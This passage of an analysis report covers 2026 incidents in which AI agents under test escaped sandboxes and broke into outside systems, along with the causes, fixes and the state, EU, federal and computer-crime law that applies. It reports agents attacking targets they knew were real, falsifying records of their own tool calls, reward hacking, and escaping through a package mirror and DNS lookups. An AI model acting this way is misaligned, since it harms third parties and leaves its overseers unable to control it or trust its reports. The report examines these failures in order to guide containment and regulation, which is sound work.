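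But misconfiguration doesn't explain what the models did once they had evidence that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that they were real, then reasoned itself out of that conclusion. Anthropic's revised assessment of 31 August still described a failure of operational security, but it also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

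AISI's case is also hard to explain as a misconfiguration, because the internet connection was deliberate. The prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. It included no rules for using the open internet, which AISI thinks may have contributed to the incident. Still, a person hired for the same exercise would hardly need to be told not to use a stranger's access token.

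The alternative explanation is that training taught the models to take forbidden routes. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model can sometimes earn the reward by exploiting a loophole, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found examples in the training of the models behind the July break-in. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no such setting. It gave itself full control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded this too.

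OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that fed into the main model. That model had also trained during the weeks when agents were using the mirror to send messages and reach the internet, so by July it may have been repeating what had worked. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from looking back at a single model that was changing in other ways at the same time.

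Anthropic tested the cause more directly by training a large model on 80 real training environments that the company knew were open to reward hacking. It then put the model through simulated scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

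That comparison is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents. Every environment in the experiment was faulty, whereas Anthropic flagged just over 10% of those in its regular training during a review in April. The experiment also used another language model to simulate the results of every tool call.

OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold under the instructions and harness it uses in production. It names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. Configuration therefore matters a great deal, including the instructions a model receives as well as its network settings.

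The result is preliminary, and "can drop" may describe the best case. OpenAI gives the relative drop but not the underlying rates. As a rough example, a hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would leave seven. That could be enough for a breach, since a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials.

The choice of model also seems to matter, though there is less evidence for this. Anthropic found that, with a similar open connection at Irregular, Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it had recognised as real, while the newer research model stopped.

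The two explanations are compatible, because the configuration determined what the agents could reach and training affected whether they would use it. A properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and Meta, whatever the models' tendencies. Ordinary care may not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents found previously unknown flaws in the one service they could contact. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Better training alone would not be enough either, because even a low rate of misbehaviour is dangerous at a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time.

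### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some of these changes within days of the July alert and described others in August as still under way:

- It removed the package mirror from the affected research environment and cut the private links between that environment and a service that fetched web pages.
- It required every workload there to run in a microVM. High-risk code elsewhere in its research systems must now also run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
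- It blocked all outbound connections at first, and is now limiting research clusters to a short list of approved destinations.
- It put two separate layers of network control around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that a single flaw should not open a route out.
- It added controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents had created new gateways that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.
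- It is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services that agents can contact.
- It is adding sensors on host machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and is using its own models to attack its research environments in search of gaps.

Removing the mirror closed the route that agents had used since May. Most of the other repairs are meant to limit what an agent can do once it gets past a barrier, which is sensible after a break-in that relied on unknown flaws. The claim that the repairs work comes mostly from OpenAI itself, since the outside assessment by Wijk and colleagues did not cover them. The escape through domain name lookups in September showed that at least one gap remained, though OpenAI's monitoring caught it quickly.

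The failures in May and June were organisational, and better sandboxes would not have fixed them. OpenAI is therefore also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Under such rules, the on-call staff who let the June run continue could have checked whether its behaviour met a defined threshold for escalation.

Both companies are also trying to give agents less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because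 an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

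## What laws and bills require, and the penalties they set

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own fixes after the summer's break-ins and could in principle undo them, but a law could make some of them compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers, the European Union has a broader one, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Legislators wrote most of these laws and bills before July 2026, at a time when few people expected one company's test to lead to a break-in at another.

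### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties and all the fines apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

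SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics the plan must cover but lets the company decide how to address each one. One topic is the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Another is cybersecurity, but only to stop people from stealing or altering unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This differs from containment, which protects outsiders from the model. The law contains nothing about sandboxes, network limits or the credentials an agent may hold.

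A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The agents that entered Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but nothing published suggests damage on that scale.

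SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require developers to tell an organisation that an agent has entered its systems, although data breach laws may.

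The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Whether OpenAI committed this last violation in July depends largely on what it had promised in its framework.

California considered tougher rules in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out that bill's requirements for safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, and the ability to shut a model down completely, as well as its penalties based on the cost of computing. Legislators also weakened SB 53 through amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according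 to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's resulting text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions almost word for word and differs mainly in enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

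The department also has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This authority may matter more than the fines, because it lets the department add detail without a new statute. How far the department could go on containment is untested. The final act leaves out the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

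Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The penalties match New York's, plus $1,000 a day for a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. Victims can't sue under the Illinois or New York act.

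The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, with access to technical experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied, on any material deviations, and on its internal controls, including whether it gave senior staff real power to carry out the plan. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

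Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. That description overstates what the act requires for containment. The auditor checks compliance with the act's framework duties, and the act does not require anyone to test whether a sandbox contains an agent.

### The European Union's AI Act

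The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act fits agents poorly. Most agents count as AI systems, but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are safety-related parts of regulated products, or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. A bug-fixing agent or a shop's refund agent would probably not qualify. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

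The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its provider must identify and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, including through extensive cybersecurity measures and precautions against misuse. Article 101 of the Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, 100 times the highest state penalty for a single violation.

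Gardhouse and colleagues trace the poor fit to three assumptions: that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. Agents make all three less reliable. A deployer can add a database connector or a new credential long after the developer has assessed the model. The developer may never hear about the connector, and the deployer may not know how the model behaves when something blocks it.

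### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most forceful of the federal bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it on 23 July 2026. The draft covers a model if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

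Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which can take any of these forms:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
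- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

If the department finds that an incident has occurred, it can order a response proportionate to the danger, from slowing the model to shutting it down. The company must preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. Penalties are up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department must consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting the amount, and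 a company that fixes a minor or technical violation within 30 days pays no penalty.

None of these provisions requires a company to contain an agent. The bill requires an off switch, but stopping the model was only part of the clean-up in July.

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write standards that help organisations list every agent on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, watch for prompt injection and for agents exceeding their limits, and cut off an agent's access at any time (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). NIST would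 have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations.

The bill would work through government purchasing, by requiring agencies and federal contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The sponsor's summary mentions no fine. An inventory of this kind would help a company that has lost track of its own agents more than it would help a victim like Hugging Face, because an intruding agent that uses a stolen key has no reason to carry proof of who built it.

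Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to permission scoping. It covers agents that shop, book travel or manage accounts for consumers, and would require large online platforms to give those agents access. Under the draft described in his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a user could revoke an agent's authority at any time. The agent could not pass that authority to another agent without the user's specific consent, and would have to record its actions as it took them. The consent rule addresses the kind of attack that Ji and colleagues demonstrated, in which one agent got another to open a front door. Platforms could also limit how often an agent sends requests, which would help reduce the overloading of public websites.

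Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could revoke their registration for repeated violations. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault in a popular agent could be very expensive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, whether through its own error or through prompt injection. The firm also says that requiring platforms to admit agents might give attackers more ways in.

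The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June, is closer to Illinois's approach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have federally certified bodies audit large developers' compliance with transparency rules. According to ArcaMax, it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so it could displace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit is finished. Two other bills would enforce containment through liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend liability for hacking, and the AI LEAD Act would use product liability.

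None of these proposals has become law. In an August interview with CNBC, Lieu was still pressing for the Kill Switch Act to pass before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Sabin noted in September that AI bills had gained little traction in this Congress, and the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI companies less competitive. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

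### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

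These deadlines come much sooner than Illinois's, and the Accord already covers four companies whose models broke into outside systems. Their order is awkward, though, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Because the Accord is voluntary, it sets no fine for a company that misses a deadline or disregards its auditor's findings.

### Why a rule for deployed models would have missed the break-ins

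The Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of a rule that can apply to the right companies and still miss a break-in because of where it happened. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. Anadolu Agency concluded that the incident would not necessarily have activated the law, even though the sponsors cited it as a reason to pass one. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters could not have had the case in mind.

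A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI would have a good argument that the agents were still trying to pass ExploitGym. The incidents at Irregular, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute would raise the same difficulty.

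The commercial thresholds create another gap. Read literally, the bill covers a company only for technology that it offers to outsiders and that earned it $500 million. Almost all the agents in the July attack were runs of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Such a model has no customers or revenue. The gap also affects training, which may fall outside the exception because it is not testing. For instance, when agents in training used the package mirror to reach the internet in May, the bill might not have applied to their underlying models.

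Even without these gaps, the emergency power would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because the department can give an order only after it finds that an incident has occurred. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion had ended.

The state laws' definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so sending a model to Irregular would not trigger a transparency report. But the framework must cover internal use, and the duty to report incidents applies whether or not the model is on sale. The exception for testing covers only deceptive behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym tests whether an agent can exploit software and was not designed to elicit false logs. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own tool calls, so a regulator could argue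 that the incident was reportable if the deception also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The main obstacle to reporting under these laws is the amount of harm they require. A model breaking into a company's database, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, is a serious intrusion, but it falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even if a state closed the deployment gap completely, it could still receive no report of such an intrusion.

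The EU's AI Act has a gap more like the federal one. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. On a plain reading, this would exempt a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available.

Tests deserve different treatment because testers deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown or hide what they are doing. If every time a model did so counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. A better exception would depend on where the effects occur. It would exempt misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment, but anything that reached an outside system without its owner's permission would count as an incident, whatever the agent was supposed to be doing. Testers could still provoke a model as much as they liked, and all the break-ins of 2026 would count.

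In August, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and monitoring during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request would apply the law in the right setting, training and evaluation, and its examples are the kind of harm that actually happened. Warner's package includes a related bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment.

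Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that OpenAI's proposal could protect established companies from competition. OpenAI has already paid for its monitoring, and newer companies would have to catch up. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and that "early-stage teams often cannot."

SB 53's $500 million threshold resolves most of this concern for now, as long as the new duties apply only to large developers. But that would exempt smaller companies, whose agents can break into a server just as well. Kimura accepts that the rules could favour OpenAI and still be necessary.

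### Prescribed techniques, tested resistance or an audited plan

A law that covered training and evaluation would settle where a containment duty applies, but legislators would still have to decide what the duty requires. They could list the techniques a company must use, set a level of resistance its sandbox must reach in a test, or have an auditor check that the company follows its own plan. The states have chosen to rely on companies' own plans, and so far only Illinois also requires an auditor to check that companies follow them.

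A prescriptive rule might require any agent that can write attack code to run in a virtual machine with only the credentials its task needs. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that such requirements should depend on an agent's authority. An assistant that summarises memos would need few controls. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money would need isolation, limited credentials, human approval for major actions, strict logs and a reliable way to shut it down. He thinks authority is easier to observe than intelligence, and therefore easier to regulate, since a system either can or cannot reach a protected database.

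A company can install everything on the list and still have a security hole, as OpenAI did with its package mirror. Authority is also not always as easy to observe as Tsipursky suggests, since Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about whether their models could reach the internet. A list also becomes outdated quickly, and a company that has met it may see no reason to do more.

Better drafting would address part of this. A rule could forbid any route to the internet, direct or indirect, as OpenAI now does for its high-risk workloads. A regulator could revise the list every year, as Homeland Security would revise its definitions under the Kill Switch Act. Even a crude list would have helped in the simpler cases. If testers had been required to try connecting to the internet from inside the sandbox before each test, they would probably have found the open connections at Irregular and Meta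 within minutes.

A performance rule would judge a sandbox by whether it contains the model, regardless of the equipment used. Independent testers might run a capable model inside the sandbox, tell it to get out, and fail the company if it reaches a marked server outside. This approach suits companies with different systems, and it could uncover a flaw in a package mirror that nobody had thought to list.

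Passing such a test is weaker evidence of containment than it seems. If a model makes *n* independent attempts to escape and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. At a rate of 0.3%, 20,000 agents making one attempt each would escape about 60 times. To be 95% confident that the expected number of escapes is below one, the tester would need to see about 60,000 attempts fail. Real attempts also aren't independent, because agents can share what they find, and the next model may be better at escaping than the one tested.

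A regulator can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. It could require a new test for each more capable model and each major change to the sandbox. It could also test the alarms by having a tester deliberately open a route and measuring how long the staff take to notice and stop the run. That needs far fewer attempts, because a working alarm should go off nearly every time. Anthropic already asks its outside testers for a supervised escape attempt, so the method is practical. The escape test also needs careful containment.

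Under an audit rule like Illinois's, a company writes its own plan and an outside auditor checks that the company follows it. The company knows its systems better than any legislator, and it can change the plan when the technology changes. But the company also sets its own standard, and a precise plan gives it more ways to break the law than a vague one. A company whose plan promises "appropriate isolation" could pass an audit with the same package mirror that failed at OpenAI.

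Publishing the plans provides some protection, since researchers and rival companies can compare them and point out weak ones. New York's regulator may also be able to demand more detail. The better argument for audits is that they can examine the organisation. A sandbox test would not have shown why OpenAI failed to act on the warnings in May and June, but an auditor might have found out by asking who could stop a run and how a warning reached that person.

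Each method therefore suits a different kind of failure. A short list of compulsory checks would catch careless configuration, escape tests would find some of the unknown flaws, and audits are most useful for slow escalation and hasty restarts. A sensible law would use all three, starting with the compulsory checks because they would have prevented the most incidents for the least effort. The state laws instead rely on audits, which examine the sandbox least directly.

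### The rules compared

"Large developers" in the table are those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What it demands | Setting | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53**, California; in force | Mainly large developers | Follow a published risk plan; report incidents in 15 days | Development, internal use and deployment, but only for catastrophic risk | State officials, from companies' reports | $1m per violation |
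| **RAISE Act**, New York; from 1 January 2027 | Mainly large developers | As California, with reports in 72 hours | As California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1m, then $3m |
| **SB 315**, Illinois; from 1 January 2027, plans and audits from 2028 | Mainly large developers | As New York, plus a yearly audit | As California | Independent auditor; attorney general | $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for missing disclosure statements |
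| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose model duties; in force | Providers of models on the EU market | Identify and reduce systemic risk | Exempts research and testing before a model is on the market | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **AI Kill Switch Act**; bill | Companies earning $500m from a model that took over $100m of computing | Ability to restrict and shut down the model; report incidents in 15 days | Excludes incidents in structured testing | Homeland Security, by audit or inspection | $2m a day; $20m a day under the emergency provisions |
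| **Stop Rogue AI Act**; bill | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others | Find, verify, monitor and cut off agents | Deployment | Federal agencies, through purchasing and security programmes | No fine in the sponsor's summary |
| **AI AGENT Act**; bill | Providers of consumer agents; large platforms | Revocable authority, records, no onward delegation without consent | Deployment | FTC | Civil penalties for each affected user |
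| **White House Accord**; voluntary | Six companies | Safety team and auditor by 31 December 2026; control standards due 31 January 2027 | Depends on the coming standards | Auditors the companies hire | None |

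## Whether computer-crime law reaches the companies behind an agent

Hacking statutes predate any drafted law about AI agents. They have no general exception for tests and no threshold of 50 casualties, so they avoid the gaps in the state AI laws and the Kill Switch Act. But legislators wrote them for people who intended to break into computers, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended to. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

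### What the federal offence requires

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its broadest offence, § 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". The offences in § 1030(a)(5) cover damage.

Some elements of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are easy to satisfy. Any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce is a "protected computer", so the term covers practically every machine on the internet. The Act's definition of a person includes corporations, so a prosecutor can charge the company without arguing that a model is a legal person.

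Access is harder to determine because the Act doesn't define it. There is little doubt about who is accessing the computer when a person types the commands, but when an agent issues them, the user, the company running the model, or both could be accessing it.

An agent can access a computer without any authorisation, as when it uses a stolen key, or it can exceed the authorisation it has. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A refund agent with a key to every customer's records would therefore probably not exceed its access by reading the wrong customer's. Narrow credentials would make it clearer which areas are off limits.

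"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Merely reading a file doesn't obviously qualify. "Loss" is broader and includes the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system, plus revenue lost while a service is down.

Intent varies from one offence to another:

| Offence | What the defendant must do deliberately | Fault required for the damage | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
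|---|---|---|---|
| **(a)(2):** obtaining information | Access the computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | No damage required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| **(a)(5)(A):** sending harmful code | Send a program, code or command | Intention | 10 years |
| **(a)(5)(B):** reckless damage | Access the computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| **(a)(5)(C):** other damage | Access the computer without authorisation | None, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

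The 10-year and 5-year prison terms for damage apply only if the offence caused one of six listed harms. These include $5,000 of loss within a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more protected computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. A company can't go to prison, so its punishment is a fine.

### Does the Act already cover recklessness?

An analysis that Mondaq published shortly after Anthropic disclosed its incidents argues that § 1030(a)(5)(B) includes a recklessness standard. On this view, a company could be liable if it deliberately switched off a model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software, and left it some connection to the outside world.

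The wording doesn't support this. The offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, so the offence fits an intruder who breaks in on purpose and then carelessly damages something. A company that carelessly releases its agents has arguably been reckless about the access itself, which is not enough under any part of § 1030(a)(5).

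The two cases in the analysis share a limitation, because both defendants intended to access other people's systems, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to prevent the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. He had written the program to enter other people's computers, but it did more harm than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed against a carmaker that had deliberately sent a software update that allegedly damaged customers' vehicles. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for unintended damage after intended access.

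In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but prosecutors will still have to prove every element of the offence.

### An agent that breaks in during a test

Most of the elements are present in the Hugging Face case. The agents copied private code and put their own program on the servers, which impaired the integrity of those systems. Hugging Face had authorised none of this, and having to investigate and rebuild counts as loss. The elements still to be established are access and intent.

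A court could probably find that OpenAI accessed the servers. Dickinson Wright points to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it rather than as an agent in the legal sense. OpenAI was the one using the program, because it started the runs on its own machines for its own purposes.

But treating the agent as an instrument does not establish the company's intent. American courts normally convict a company based on what its employees did and intended, and no employee is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. There is also no established rule for attributing a program's reasoning to its owner, even though the agents' written reasoning looks like evidence of intent. One of them called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI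 Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

An argument based on what OpenAI itself knew is more promising. A person who knows that a result is practically certain can sometimes count as intending it, but knowing only of a serious risk is recklessness. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access in May, and the company restarted its tests in July after an incomplete repair. The published record suggests that staff knew agents were misusing the package mirror, but not that agents were inside another company's servers. That looks more like recklessness than intent. Internal messages could change that assessment, and a court can order OpenAI to produce them.

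In Anthropic's tests at Irregular, people had told the models to attack a target whose name matched a real company's, so the access was closer to intentional than it was at OpenAI. However, Anthropic and Irregular thought the target was fictional and that they were therefore free to attack it. That honest mistake would probably defeat a charge of intentional access without authorisation, at least for what the models did before anyone noticed the mistake.

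The Mondaq analysis advises companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a company accused of recklessness can use a documented risk analysis in its defense. But the record could hurt a company that wrote down a risk and then did little about it.

### The victim's civil claim

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would, but on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. The Mondaq analysis proposes civil claims based on recklessness or foreseeability, but these also require proof of intentional access.

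The law lists six harms, and the conduct must also involve one of the five that allow a private suit. Plaintiffs usually rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which is easy to reach after a serious break-in. If investigators charge $100 an hour, 50 hours of their work is enough. A plaintiff who relies only on this kind of loss can recover only economic damages. The suit must be filed within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage.

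Damage to ten or more computers is the harm missing from the civil list. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. If it damaged at least ten of them, the criminal penalty could increase for someone who had intended the access, but the owners couldn't sue on that basis alone. They would need another listed harm, such as combined losses of $5,000.

Section 1030(g) also bars any claim under it for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". This is a serious obstacle for a victim who claims that a company built an insecure sandbox or trained a model badly. A victim might avoid the bar by suing over how the company ran the test, such as its decision to restart the test too soon, since that is not obviously a matter of design. The bar applies only to CFAA claims and does not affect negligence or product liability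 claims under state law.

### An agent that enters with its user's permission

Most agents enter accounts because their users ask them to, but the website may still object. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. An earlier ruling seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have given that party their passwords. According to a summary on Mondaq, nobody had yet applied that rule to AI agents.

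On 9 March 2026, a district court found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what the users had agreed to, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case back. The judges based their decision on who accesses Amazon rather than on whose permission counts. They reasoned that the user accesses it with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably doesn't. According to their description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions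 for navigating the site. The judges concluded that it "cannot operate wholly independently".

This was the first federal appeals ruling on agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, welcomed the reversal (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading. That reading warrants caution because it could let a website turn a dispute over which software its customers use into a hacking claim. But a website also has a legitimate interest in keeping out an agent it considers unsafe, and after this ruling it will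 have to rely more on technical barriers and contracts.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these facts, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that they noted the limits of their holding. An agent that logs in from the developer's own servers, with no browser on the user's machine, might be treated more like Power Ventures. The reasoning gives less guidance when an agent departs from its instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an order, and the agent exploits a flaw to read other customers' orders. The user didn't direct that, so it's hard to say that the user accessed those records.

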